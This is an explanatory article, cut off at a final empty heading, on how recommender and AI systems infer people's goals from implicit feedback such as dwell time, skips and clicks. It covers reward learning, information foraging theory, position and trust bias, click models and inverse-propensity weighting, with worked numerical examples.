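# Inferring a Person's Goals from What They Linger On and Skip While Browsing

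## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from browsing?

People leave traces when they browse, such as which items they open, how long they spend on them, where they rest the pointer, and what they skip. Inferring a person's goals from browsing means treating these traces as evidence of what the person is trying to achieve, so that a computer system can help. Researchers call the traces implicit feedback because people produce them just by using a system, unlike ratings and answers, which they give on purpose. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each person in a feed or shop, have used implicit feedback since the 1990s, and developers of AI assistants now want to use it too.

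Suppose a woman opens a feed on her laptop one evening with nothing particular in mind. The feed mixes photographs, articles and short answers written by an AI model. After ten minutes the log might hold these entries among a couple of hundred others:

| Item | Logged behaviour |
|---|---|
| Photo of a tiled kitchen | On screen for 9 seconds, pointer resting on it for 4, no click |
| Article about a celebrity divorce | Click, 70 seconds on the page, scrolled to the end |
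| Article about pension rules | On screen for under a second, no click |
| AI answer about lime plaster | Click, 40 seconds on the page, scrolled a third of the way down |
| Another photo of a tiled kitchen | Click, 15 seconds on the page |

Dwell time is the time between arriving at an item, such as a page, and leaving it. The pension article is a skip because she passed over it without taking any positive action.

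She read the divorce article to the end and spent longer on it than on anything else that evening, but perhaps only out of passing curiosity. Her interest in kitchens and plaster may point to a goal, meaning something she is trying to bring about and would want an AI system to help with. An offer to find tilers and compare their prices would be welcome if she is about to redo her kitchen, but a nuisance if she just likes looking at kitchens.

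She skipped the pension item, but if asked the next morning what she would like to give more time to, she might well name the pension. That would make it an endorsed value, which is something a person says, on reflection, that they want more of, whatever holds their attention. The log contains no evidence for this value, and the skip is, if anything, evidence against it. The opposite mismatch, where people linger on things they don't endorse, is at least as familiar. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes an older version of Twitter's feed, whose ranking formula apparently left out predictions of whether a user would pause on a post. The analysis treats this omission as a good thing because ranking by such predictions would amplify posts that people "can't help rubbernecking" but would never choose to share.

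Goals are easier to infer from directed search than from open-ended exploration. Someone who types "cost of retiling a small kitchen" into a search engine has stated her need, however roughly, and her clicks only have to show which result met it. In open-ended exploration, a person browses with no assigned task or fixed goal and is partly finding out what they like. A system has to work out whether the person has a goal before it can work out which one. The person could not always put that goal into a query, either. *Learning Personal Preferences on Online Newspaper Articles from User Behaviors*, an early paper on news reading, gives people's "sometimes unconscious" interests as one reason for watching behaviour. People who are still exploring also open things they turn out to dislike, which makes their behaviour harder to learn from.

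### Why developers do not simply ask

Asking people to rate what they see would help, but few of them do it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of pointer and gaze traces on AI answers, reports that 1 to 3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which mentions it in passing, next to a 2024 citation, and didn't measure it.

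Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997), in *GroupLens*, ran a seven-week trial on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, in which 250 volunteers could rate each article with at most one extra keystroke. The volunteers often left articles unrated even after reading them. Informal comments suggested that they would rather not think about the right score. In the busiest groups, they rated as few as 1 to 2% of the articles, but this is weaker evidence, partly because nobody could open more than a small fraction of what arrived. It also isn't directly comparable with the modern figure, which is a share of users rather than articles.

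*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for learning from implicit feedback, such as clicks and copying. People who give explicit ratings are a skewed sample, since they often hold extreme opinions. Asking everyone else to rate interrupts what they are doing, whereas a system can collect implicit feedback passively.

Search engines rely heavily on clicks to infer what people want. Chat assistants get few clicks, but people do type replies, which can show whether they are satisfied. In a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations used by Wang and colleagues, an automatic labeller based on GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. That is probably much more feedback than feedback buttons would supply. However, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from training a model on this kind of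 feedback and describes it as a noisy learning signal.

Oard and Kim, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, trace this idea back to InfoScope, a Usenet filter that Stevens described in 1993. It tracked whether a person read or ignored a message, saved or deleted it, and posted a follow-up. In 1994 Morita and Shinoda followed eight Usenet readers for six weeks and found that they spent longer on the messages they rated highly. In a simulated filter, counting every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant worked better than using the messages that readers had marked relevant. Konstan and colleagues then reported from their much larger trial that predictions based on reading time were "nearly as accurate" as those based on ratings.

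Nichols reviewed these results in *Implicit Rating and Filtering* in 1997 and concluded that the effectiveness of implicit ratings "remains unproven". The GroupLens volunteers were rating articles as they read them, which may have changed how they read. Morita and Shinoda had asked people to read without a break and to judge each message only after seeing all the others. People don't ordinarily read in either of these ways. Nichols also ranked behaviours by how much one might conclude from them, with a purchase at the top and a glimpse of a title near the bottom.

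A year later, Oard and Kim's *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* distinguished examination from retention. Examination, such as opening or reading an item, begins and ends within a session. Retention, such as bookmarking, saving or printing, suggests that the person means to use the item again. If the woman saved a photo of a kitchen, that would therefore be better evidence of her goal than a long look at one. Oard and Kim summarise a later experiment in which every journal article that people printed was relevant to them, though they had read many of those articles only briefly.

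### From behaviour to a reward

AI researchers now treat the problem as one of reward learning. A reward is a number attached to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The right numbers are hard to write by hand, so designers fit them to behaviour by searching for the rewards under which the person would probably have acted as she did. They then train or steer an AI system to increase this learned reward. To fit the rewards, designers need an observation model, which is the assumed probability of each behaviour given what the person wants. Without one, they can't infer her goals from the fact that she spent 70 seconds on a page.

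The usual choice comes from the study of human decisions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers a surprising range of behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running, and so has given evidence about what the robot was about to do. Even shoes lined up by a front door are evidence, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. In each case the model takes the person to be Boltzmann-rational, choosing among the options with probability

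P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here C is the set of options, c is the one she chose, r(c) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If two thumbnails' rewards differ by 1, she is equally likely to open either when β is 0, but opens the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for good enough. They assume that her choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, and assume as little else as possible about them. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

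Browsing fits the model poorly in two ways. The first concerns the set C, the options the person chose from. A system that shows someone two items side by side knows what the options were, but in a feed it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If the woman noticed three photographs and the system assumes that she chose from thirty, it will infer that she preferred her choice to twenty-seven photographs she never saw.

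Dwelling and skipping are also not single choices from a set of options, so they need their own observation models. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of feedback its own model and uses them together to infer one hidden reward. It uses the Boltzmann form for comparisons. For a supervisor who stops a machine partway through a task, it assumes that the chance of stopping at each moment grows with the machine's accumulated mistakes. One could model leaving a page similarly, with accumulated boredom in place of mistakes.

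A person who is satisfied with an answer may still not copy it. Wang and colleagues assume that users copy an answer only when they both like it and are disposed to act on it. People paste useful facts into their notes, but they rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Not copying a line of conversation is therefore weaker evidence of dislike than not copying a useful fact.

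### A worked example

Go back to the photo of the kitchen that she opened. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that one item in five serves some goal of hers, so that the probability before she does anything is 0.2. Suppose also that she gives a long look to 60% of the items that serve the goal and to 30% of those that do not. She looks at this one for a long time. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a long look at a useful item by the probability of a long look at any item:

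(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 0.33

The long look has raised the probability from a fifth to a third. Now suppose that she is tired and idling, and gives a long look to half of the items that serve no goal:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23

The same look now gives the system almost no information. She attends to useful things as much as before but attends more to everything else. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which has fallen from 2 to 1.2. At a ratio of 1, the probability would stay at 0.2 however long she looked. Idling also weakens the evidence from items she does not look at for long. The lack of a long look lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.125 on an attentive evening, but only to 0.17 on an idle one.

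A browsing log holds thousands of looks, and weak evidence from them can add up. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that tiled kitchens in general serve one of a person's goals, and she then looks long at five of them. If a long look is twice as likely when such kitchens serve a goal as when they don't, the probability rises to 0.89. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 0.38. Both results rest on an assumption that Baur and colleagues make when they combine different kinds of feedback, which is that each observation is independent of the rest once the person's wants are fixed. But five long looks on a tired evening may all come from the tiredness, in which case they are worth little more than one.

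The ratio also depends on which of her wants the system is trying to infer. Seventy seconds on the divorce article are good evidence that it interested her, because people seldom finish something that bores them, but poor evidence of a goal, because people read gossip whether or not they have one. So to use a browsing log, a developer has to know how much more likely each behaviour is when the goal is present than when it is absent. That requires knowing how often people look for a long time at things they have no use for, as well as how often they do so at useful items.

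## Why do people stay on one item and leave another?

To estimate how likely a long look is with a goal and without one, a developer needs an account of why people stay and leave. The best-developed account is information foraging theory, which Pirolli and Card (1995) adapted from biology in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*. In biology, optimal foraging theory works out how an animal should divide its time among feeding places, or patches, to take in the most energy per hour. Information foraging theory replaces energy with valuable information. A patch, which for a bird might be a berry bush, becomes a web page, a website or a list of search results, and moving between patches takes time. Van Houten later extended the theory to video by treating stretches of a recording as patches, according to *VideoTrail* (2026).

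Pirolli and Card's theory describes the best policy but does not assume that people calculate it. People with limited knowledge and time may come close to it by using rules of thumb, and how close they come is an empirical question.

### Choosing what to open

A person browsing a feed has to guess what an item contains from cues such as its title or thumbnail. These cues are called information scent. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) makes scent one of the main parts of its theory, alongside models of which items people pursue and how long they stay with them.

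Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned scent into a number. SNIF-ACT is a computer model of a person finding her way around the web. Suppose that she wants to know about medical treatments for cancer and sees a link containing the words "patient" and "dose". Those words often occur near "medical" and "cancer" in ordinary text, so the link smells promising. For a goal G and a link L, both treated as sets of words, the model computes

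scent(G, L) = Σ Σ W(j) · S(j, i)

The sums run over every word i in the goal and every word j in the link. S(j, i) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance, and W(j) is the attention she gives to word j. The probability that she clicks a given link follows the Boltzmann formula from reward learning, with the links on the page as the options and scent in place of reward. A click is therefore evidence of how good an item looked beforehand. The woman with the feed clicked on a headline about a divorce, and the article may have been better or worse than she expected from the headline.

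Fu and Pirolli first tested the model on four people with two tasks, one of which was to find a site selling a set of posters from the film *Antz*. These people clicked 91 links, of which 19 had the highest scent on their page and 15 had the second highest. In the second version of the model, a simulated user reads links in order and picks one that seems good enough. Fu and Pirolli compared its predictions with the clicks of 74 people doing 16 tasks on two websites. It accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people clicked each link on Yahoo's help pages, and 69% on a company's internal site. The earlier version, in which the user weighs every link on the page before choosing, accounted for 62% and 35%. A rival model, in which position alone determines when the user stops reading, accounted for 45% and 3%.

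These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Fu and Pirolli left out the least visited pages and returned the model to the person's path whenever it chose a different link. Of 19 links that the earlier version often chose and people did not, 14 were mostly high-scent links near the bottom of a page. People had apparently settled for something higher up, which is one reason clicks depend on an item's position.

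A person uses scent to estimate what an item is worth, then decides whether it is worth her time. Pirolli and Card's diet model, named after an animal's choice of prey, ranks items by profitability, which is the expected gain divided by the time needed to deal with the item. She should work down the ranking and include a kind of item only if its profitability is at least the average rate she would get from the better kinds alone, counting the time spent finding them.

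Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good photo yields 6 units of value in 2 seconds, and an article yields 40 units in 40 seconds, or 1 per second. If someone browsing a feed finds a good photo after every 2 seconds of scrolling, photos alone give her 6 units every 4 seconds, or 1.5 per second, so she should skip every article, however many the feed contains. If she has to scroll for 10 seconds to find each good photo, photos give her only 0.5 per second, and she should open the same articles she skipped before. Under this model, a skip shows that an item offered less value per second than she could get from the rest of the feed, and she might gladly open it in a feed with less to offer.

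### When to leave

Once she has opened an item, she has to decide when to stop. Pirolli and Card took their answer from the biologist Eric Charnov, whose marginal value theorem of 1976 gives the stay that yields the most in the long run. Suppose that a share p(i) of the items she opens are of type i, that such an item has yielded g(i, t) after t seconds, and that reaching the next item takes T seconds. If she spends t(i) seconds on each item of type i, her long-run rate of gain is

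R = Σ p(i) · g(i, t(i)) / (T + Σ p(i) · t(i))

An extra moment on an item adds a little to both the top and the bottom of this fraction. It raises R only if her rate of gain in that moment is above R, just as another exam raises a student's average only if the mark is above that average. When an item's returns diminish, she should therefore stay only until its current rate falls to R, and this threshold is the same for every item, good or bad.

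Suppose an item yields A√t after t seconds, where A is how much it has to offer. Its returns diminish, with the first second yielding as much as the next three together. If all items are alike and it takes T seconds to get from one to the next, the average rate of gain is A√t / (T + t), and the current rate at time t is A / (2√t). Setting these equal gives t = T, so the best stay doesn't depend on A. With T = 4, a person should spend 4 seconds on each item whether A is 10 or 20. She gains twice as much when A is 20, 5 units a second rather than 2.5, but her dwell times are the same.

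Now mix the two kinds equally. The leaving rule A / (2√t) = R gives a stay of t = A² / (4R²) and a gain of A² / (2R) from each item. Averaging over the two kinds, the stay is 62.5 / R² seconds and the gain is 125 / R. The long-run rate must equal the average gain divided by the average time including the 4 seconds of travel, so

R = (125 / R) / (4 + 62.5 / R²)

which gives R² = 15.625, or R ≈ 3.95. The stays are then 1.6 seconds for items with A = 10 and 6.4 seconds for items with A = 20. The same calculation fills in the rest of this table.

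| What the feed contains | Seconds to reach the next item | Stay when A = 10 | Stay when A = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of item only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal mix of A = 10 and A = 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Equal mix of A = 20 and A = 40 | 4 | none in the feed | 1.6 |
| Equal mix of A = 10 and A = 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

Within a row, better items get longer stays, so dwell time ranks them correctly. It exaggerates the differences, though, because an item with twice as much to offer gets four times as long. Comparisons between rows are misleading because an item with A = 20 gets 6.4 seconds among poorer items and 1.6 among richer ones, and doubling the loading time doubles every stay. A developer could remove the effect of loading time by dividing each stay by the session's average, which in this example always equals T, but the effect of the neighbouring items would remain.

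The shape of the gain curve matters as well as its height. If the yield is A times the cube root of t, and all items are alike, the best stay is only T / 2, because more of the value comes early. Pirolli and Card made a similar point about Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted documents into clusters. It listed the titles in each cluster in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate and there was no good moment to leave partway. Listing the most relevant titles first would bring diminishing returns, and improving the order further would raise the rate of gain while shortening the best stay. Readers may likewise spend less time on an article that makes its main point in the opening paragraph than on one that makes it later, even if they prefer the first.

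### Do web users behave this way?

The prediction about loading time is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can slow a website down. Taylor and Dennis (2006), in *Information Search on the Web*, did this in two experiments where people made decisions using information spread over several pages. Noticeable but tolerable delays led people to examine more on each page and move between pages less. The total amount of information they examined stayed the same in the first experiment and rose in the second. A closely related paper by Dennis and Taylor, *Information Foraging on the Web*, also found that people searched more with a seven-second delay.

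This supports the direction of the prediction but not the proportional relationship in the worked example. Taylor, Dennis and Cummings (2013), in *Situation normality and the shape of search*, found that search within a page rose only once the delay passed a certain point. Small differences in loading time may therefore not change people's behaviour. If so, dividing every stay by the loading time would overcorrect.

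A delay attached to one item has a different effect from a delay between all of them. In *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search*, Smith, Ralph and colleagues (2019) asked people to learn as much as they could from videos behind six icons, which took between 0 and 30 seconds to load. People avoided the slow videos and abandoned them more often. The diet model explains this well, because waiting for a particular video increases the time it takes and so lowers what a person gains from it per unit of time. A system that treated these choices as judgments of the videos' content would have been partly measuring how long the videos took to load.

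There is less evidence about how neighbouring items affect attention. *Fragmented Visual Attention in Web Browsing* describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of 18 people as they explored newsfeeds. The number and mix of items on the screen affected how people's attention moved between articles. This is consistent with information foraging theory, but 18 people are too few to estimate how much to correct for neighbouring items in a feed. There is even less evidence for AI chatbots. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) extends the theory to them as a list of initial hypotheses.

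In the second version of SNIF-ACT, going back becomes more appealing as the average scent of the links read so far falls below the average on earlier pages. This resembles Charnov's rule, with memory of earlier pages used in place of the average rate of the surroundings. The model accounted for 80% of the variation in how often people went back from each page on the Yahoo site and 73% on the company site. In the first study, which had four participants, average scent also dropped just before people left a website, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size (p = 0.56).

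This doesn't confirm the marginal value theorem itself, because SNIF-ACT compares how promising links look, whereas Charnov's rule concerns a person's actual rate of gain. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) made a similar criticism in *Patch leaving in humans* of an earlier web model of Pirolli's, which they found had no connection to the patch models that biologists use.

### How the chance of leaving changes during a visit

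Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, looked at ordinary browsing on a far larger scale. They took two weeks of logs from a browser plug-in and kept the 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 recorded visits each. For every page they fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last before they fail. Here the "failure" is a visitor leaving. For someone still on the page after t seconds, the chance of leaving in the next instant is proportional to

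h(t) = (k / λ) · (t / λ)^(k − 1)

The constant λ sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The chance of leaving stays the same throughout the visit if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1.

On 98.5% of the pages, k was below 1. For education pages the median was 0.65, which means that a visitor who has stayed a minute is 42% as likely to leave in the next instant as one who has stayed five seconds. For pages about vehicles the median was 0.80, which makes that figure about 60%. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "screen-and-glean", in which people first skim a page to see whether it is useful, then settle down to read if they decide it is. Because k was lower for less entertaining kinds of page, they suggest that people screen those pages more harshly.

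This pattern would conflict with Charnov's rule if every visitor got the same diminishing returns from a page and followed the rule exactly, because they would all leave at the same moment and the chance of leaving would jump from zero to 100%. But visitors differ, and pooling them can produce a falling chance of leaving even if no individual's chance falls. Suppose half of a page's visitors have a steady 20% chance of leaving each second and the other half a steady 1%. The average chance among those still there starts at 10.5% and falls to 1.3% after 20 seconds, because almost all the impatient visitors have gone. Liu and colleagues pooled all visitors to each page, so we can't tell from their data whether people screen a page and then settle or whether some were never interested. The difference matters a lot for inferring goals, because staying past the first few seconds is a sign of which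 kind of visitor someone is if the crowd is mixed, but a sign that the page passed an inspection if everyone screens.

The page itself also shapes these times. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict λ and k from a page's words, size and loading behaviour, with no information about its visitors. The model beat a guess based on the average page for 724 of 955 test pages. Among the text features, document length mattered most. So a long stay partly reflects how much there was to read, whether or not it also means that the person was satisfied.

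### Where people depart from the best policy

The web studies don't show whether people leave at the best moment, because nobody knows the true gain curve of a web page. Hutchinson and colleagues avoided this problem with a computer fishing game in which they controlled the gains. In the study, 100 people played for 45 minutes and were paid for each fish they caught. Fish surfaced less often as a pond emptied, and moving to a new pond took 15 or 25 seconds. When the number of fish varied randomly between ponds, the best policy was to leave each pond after about 93 seconds of fishing, no matter how many fish the player had caught there.

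In a fishing game, people stayed at ponds much too long. They also stayed longer at ponds where they had caught more, whether or not that was sensible. This is a good rule when some ponds are far richer than others, because a catch is then a sign of a rich pond, but it was a mistake in two of the game's four versions. In one of those, every pond started with nine or ten fish, so each catch just meant that fewer remained. People seemed to decide when to leave mainly by how long they had waited since the last fish. They may have overstayed partly because they wanted the next fish as soon as possible, and moving guaranteed a wait.

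Other predictions of the theory were more accurate. People left a pond sooner if the previous one had gone well, as they should if they were comparing the current pond with a remembered average. They also left earlier as the game went on. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* gave people a visual search task and found that only some overstayed, while the rest responded to falling returns as the theorem predicts. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* goes further, saying that the theorem describes foraging behaviour well in general. That seems fair for whether stays get longer or shorter, but too generous for how long people stayed in the fishing game.

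These findings make a browsing log harder to interpret in two ways. First, a person starting a session hasn't yet learned how good the other items are, so she might look at the same photo for a different length of time in the first minute than in the tenth. Second, *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task is affected by mood-related arousal* reports that people's mood and arousal affected how they balanced staying against moving on. It is unclear whether people overstay in feeds as they did at ponds, because moving to the next item in a feed takes a flick of the finger rather than 25 seconds.

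### When there is no task

In all the experiments with a measured gain, the researchers decided what counted as gain: fish in the game, facts about a website for the people whom SNIF-ACT imitated, and relevant documents in Scatter/Gather. Pirolli and Card stated that the value of information depends on the larger task the search serves, such as choosing a graduate school or planning for retirement, and is not a property of the document. They allowed for tasks that are vague and change along the way, but the woman with the feed may not have a task at all.

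The formula for scent adds up associations between the words of a link and the words of a person's goal. Without a task, there are no goal words, so every link has a scent of zero and the model clicks at random. A developer could run the model backwards to find the goal words that would best explain a person's clicks, such as "tile", "kitchen" and "plaster". But this procedure returns a best-fitting set of words for anyone who clicks on anything, including someone who is only passing the time.

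The leaving rule has a similar weakness. If the only evidence that she gained something is that she stayed, no length of stay can contradict the theory. The gain could be amusement, relief from boredom, or knowledge of her own tastes if she is curious about them. In the square-root example, any stay of t seconds is optimal for an item with A = 2R√t. She spent 70 seconds on the divorce article and 15 on the second kitchen photo, so by this rule the article must have offered her about 2.2 times as much gain. The theory doesn't identify what she gained, and even the ratio assumes that a long article and a photograph have gain curves of the same shape.

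The overall level of her gains also can't be identified from dwell times, however many are recorded. If she follows Charnov's rule, doubling A for every item in the feed doubles R and leaves every stay unchanged, so an evening she thoroughly enjoyed can produce the same log as one half as rewarding.

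## How much do clicks depend on where an item is shown?

People look at some parts of a screen much more than others, and they rarely click on things they haven't noticed. Items near the top of a list therefore get more clicks than equally good items further down. Researchers call this position bias. A system has to estimate how much an item's position contributed to a click before it can treat the click as evidence of what someone wants.

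Click counts alone can't show how much position matters, because search engines try to put the best results first. Agichtein, Brill and colleagues, in *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences*, compared clicks from more than 120,000 searches with human judges' ratings of the results. When the best result was in second place, it drew the most clicks, but many people still clicked on the irrelevant result above it. They might have clicked without looking further, or seen both results and trusted the search engine's order. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on where people looked.

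### Looking and trusting

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase gave usable recordings of 29 students. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. They looked less at results after the second, and much less from around the sixth, where they had to start scrolling. After scrolling, they looked at the remaining results fairly evenly, so rank seems to have mattered less there than whether a result was visible at the start.

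In the second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of Google's results for some students. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal list, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked from its title and summary. This table shows what students did when the judges preferred one of the top two results to the other.

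| Order shown | Which result looked better | Result pages | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 36 | 10 | 7 |

If order had no influence, the better-looking result should get the click equally often in either place. With the normal list, it got the click 19 times out of 20 when it was first and only 2 times out of 7 when it was second. The swapped list gave a similar pattern. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people click on a highly ranked result partly because they trust the search engine to have ranked it well. This is different from not looking at a result at all, as when someone never scrolls to the eighth one. A person with trust bias may read two results and still pick the worse one because it came first.

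The size of trust bias is uncertain because these counts come from only 11 students. The experiment also doesn't fully separate trust from examination. When students clicked the first result in the first phase, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time, so some clicks that look like misplaced trust may have come from students who never compared the two.

Students did respond to quality. Reversing the list moved the average clicked result from rank 2.7 to rank 4.0 and cut clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. But students also lowered their standards and clicked on results that the judges considered worse. As in foraging theory, whether someone opens an item depends on what else is available.

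Joachims and colleagues therefore suggest reading clicks as comparisons. If a student clicked on the third result but not the second, she had probably seen both and preferred the third. Judges agreed with 81% of such comparisons in the first phase, not far below their 89.5% agreement with each other. Accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher when the researchers changed the order of the results. However, these comparisons can only support moving a lower result up, so a click on the first result yields no comparison.

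### Hotels in random order

A much larger experiment comes from the travel site Expedia, which listed hotels in random order for about a third of the 166,036 searches in a set of data it released. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used these searches to separate a hotel's place from its quality. The average hotel got a click about 4% of the time. Compared with hotels in place 21 or lower, and after adjusting for differences such as price and star rating, the chance of a click was higher by

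- 6.2 percentage points in places 1 to 5
- 2.7 points in places 6 to 10
- 1.4 points in places 11 to 15
- 0.8 points in places 16 to 20.

Once someone clicked on a hotel, its position in the list had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. The estimated difference in booking rates between the top five positions and positions 21 and below was 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28. About 7% of clicks on randomly ordered hotels led to a booking, and a difference of even one percentage point would probably have been detected. Hotels near the top still got more bookings because more people opened their pages.

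When Expedia used its normal order, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click, since they tended to be better hotels. Someone with only these data would have overestimated the effect of position on clicks.

Ursu also investigated why people click near the top. Expedia often filled certain places with an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel, which pushed the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels. People were less likely to click on a hotel that had been pushed down. Ursu concludes that lower hotels get fewer clicks because they take more effort to reach, not simply because people expect them to be worse. The published article, also called *The Power of Rankings* (2018), puts the average effect of position at $1.92, which is less than earlier studies had estimated without random ordering.

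This explanation gives only a small role to the trust in the ranking that Joachims and colleagues found among Google users. The difference may be real, because hotel listings show the price, star rating and review score, so shoppers have less need to rely on the order. But the Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, and they oversample searches that ended in a booking, so 7% isn't the true booking rate. Still, position affected which hotels people considered but had no visible effect on what they decided afterwards. For inferring goals, this suggests that position distorts what people do after opening an item less than it distorts their decision to open it.

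### Three models of clicking

Click models turn these ideas into observation models for clicks. The simplest one multiplies two numbers:

P(click) = examination × relevance

Examination is the probability that the person looks at the place on the screen where the item is shown. Relevance is the probability that she clicks on the item if she looks at it. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) gives the same model with yes-or-no values, so the person clicks only if she sees the item and finds it relevant. Training on raw clicks therefore makes a system favour whatever the previous system displayed prominently.

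Because the model multiplies examination by relevance, a better position raises the click rate more for a more relevant item. Raising examination from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 30 percentage points to the click rate of a hotel with a relevance of 0.5, but only 6 points if the relevance is 0.1. This fits a finding by Greminger (2022), also from random ordering at Expedia, that position matters more for cheaper and otherwise more desirable hotels.

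The cascade model, which Craswell and colleagues proposed in 2008, makes examination depend on the items above. A person reads from the top, clicks on the first result that seems relevant, and stops. If result i has relevance r(i), then

P(click on i) = r(i) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(i − 1))

Suppose three results have relevances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Everyone examines the first, 80% examine the second, and 40% examine the third. The click rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the third result gets half as many clicks as the second, although they are equally relevant. It also gets as many clicks as the first, which is much less relevant.

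The cascade model assumes that a user clicks at most one result per search and looks at nothing below it. Joachims and colleagues found that students read roughly from top to bottom, but about half the time they had also looked at the result just below the one they chose before clicking.

Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network (2009) allows several clicks and separates how attractive a result looks from how satisfying it turns out to be. It works as follows:

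1. The person examines the first result.
2. If she examines result i, she clicks on it with probability a(i).
3. If she clicks, the page satisfies her with probability s(i), and she stops.
4. If she doesn't click, or isn't satisfied, she moves on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up.

The probability that she examines the next result, given that she examined result i, is therefore γ × (1 − a(i) × s(i)). Suppose γ is 0.9 and two results each attract half of the people who see them. If one satisfies 80% of the people who open it, 54% of those who see it go on to the next result, compared with 81% if the other satisfies 20%. The model can use clicks on later results as evidence that an article was less satisfying than its headline suggested.

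Both models assume that people leave once they are satisfied. That assumption is reasonable for someone looking up the height of a mountain, but much less so for someone browsing a feed for pleasure. She may keep scrolling because she liked the last kitchen photo. A dynamic Bayesian network trained on searches would wrongly infer that the photo had not satisfied her.

### Correcting for examination

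If a system knows how often people examine each position, it can correct for position by dividing an item's clicks by its propensity, the probability that a person examines it. This is called inverse-propensity weighting. For example, a search result at rank 5 may get fewer clicks than a worse one at rank 1 because fewer people examine it, so the method gives each of its clicks more weight.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
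|---|---|---|
| True probability of examination | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| True relevance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Click rate divided by the true examination | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Click rate divided by 0.9 and, wrongly, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The raw click rates put the worse result ahead. Dividing each rate by the true probability that people examine that rank restores the right order. This counts each click at rank 1 as about 1.1 clicks and each click at rank 5 as about 3.3. But if a developer assumes that people examine rank 5 with probability 0.8, the correction is too weak and the worse result stays ahead.

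In this example, the results stay in the same order as long as the estimate for rank 5 is below 0.75, which is a wide margin. The margin is much narrower when the results are closer in relevance. If the result at rank 5 had a relevance of 0.25, its click rate would be 0.075, and any estimate above 0.375 would reverse the order.

Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance. If people look at a position only 1% of the time, each click there counts as 100. An item with a relevance of 0.5 would get about five clicks in a thousand showings, and two extra lucky clicks would raise its estimated relevance to 0.7. Developers can cap the weights, but this leaves some of the bias.

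Dividing doesn't remove trust bias either. Suppose trust leads people to click half of the top results they would otherwise have skipped. The click rate at rank 1 becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.6, which again puts the worse result ahead. In 2020, Vardasbi and colleagues proposed an affine correction that subtracts the clicks due to trust before rescaling. Here, it gives (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, the true relevance. The correction requires a second set of unknowns, the strength of trust at each rank.

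Agichtein and colleagues had tried a simpler correction, subtracting the average click rate at each rank from an item's own rate. The difference closely matched the judges' ratings. However, as they partly acknowledge, the average at rank 1 includes clicks that top results received because they were good, so subtracting it penalises those results too much.

Hager, de Rijke and Zoeter (2022), in *Are Neural Click Models Pointwise IPS Rankers?*, showed that when the amount of position bias is known, neural networks built on a click model aim to recover true relevance, as inverse-propensity weighting does. Both methods still require knowing the amount of position bias.

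### A test on real searches

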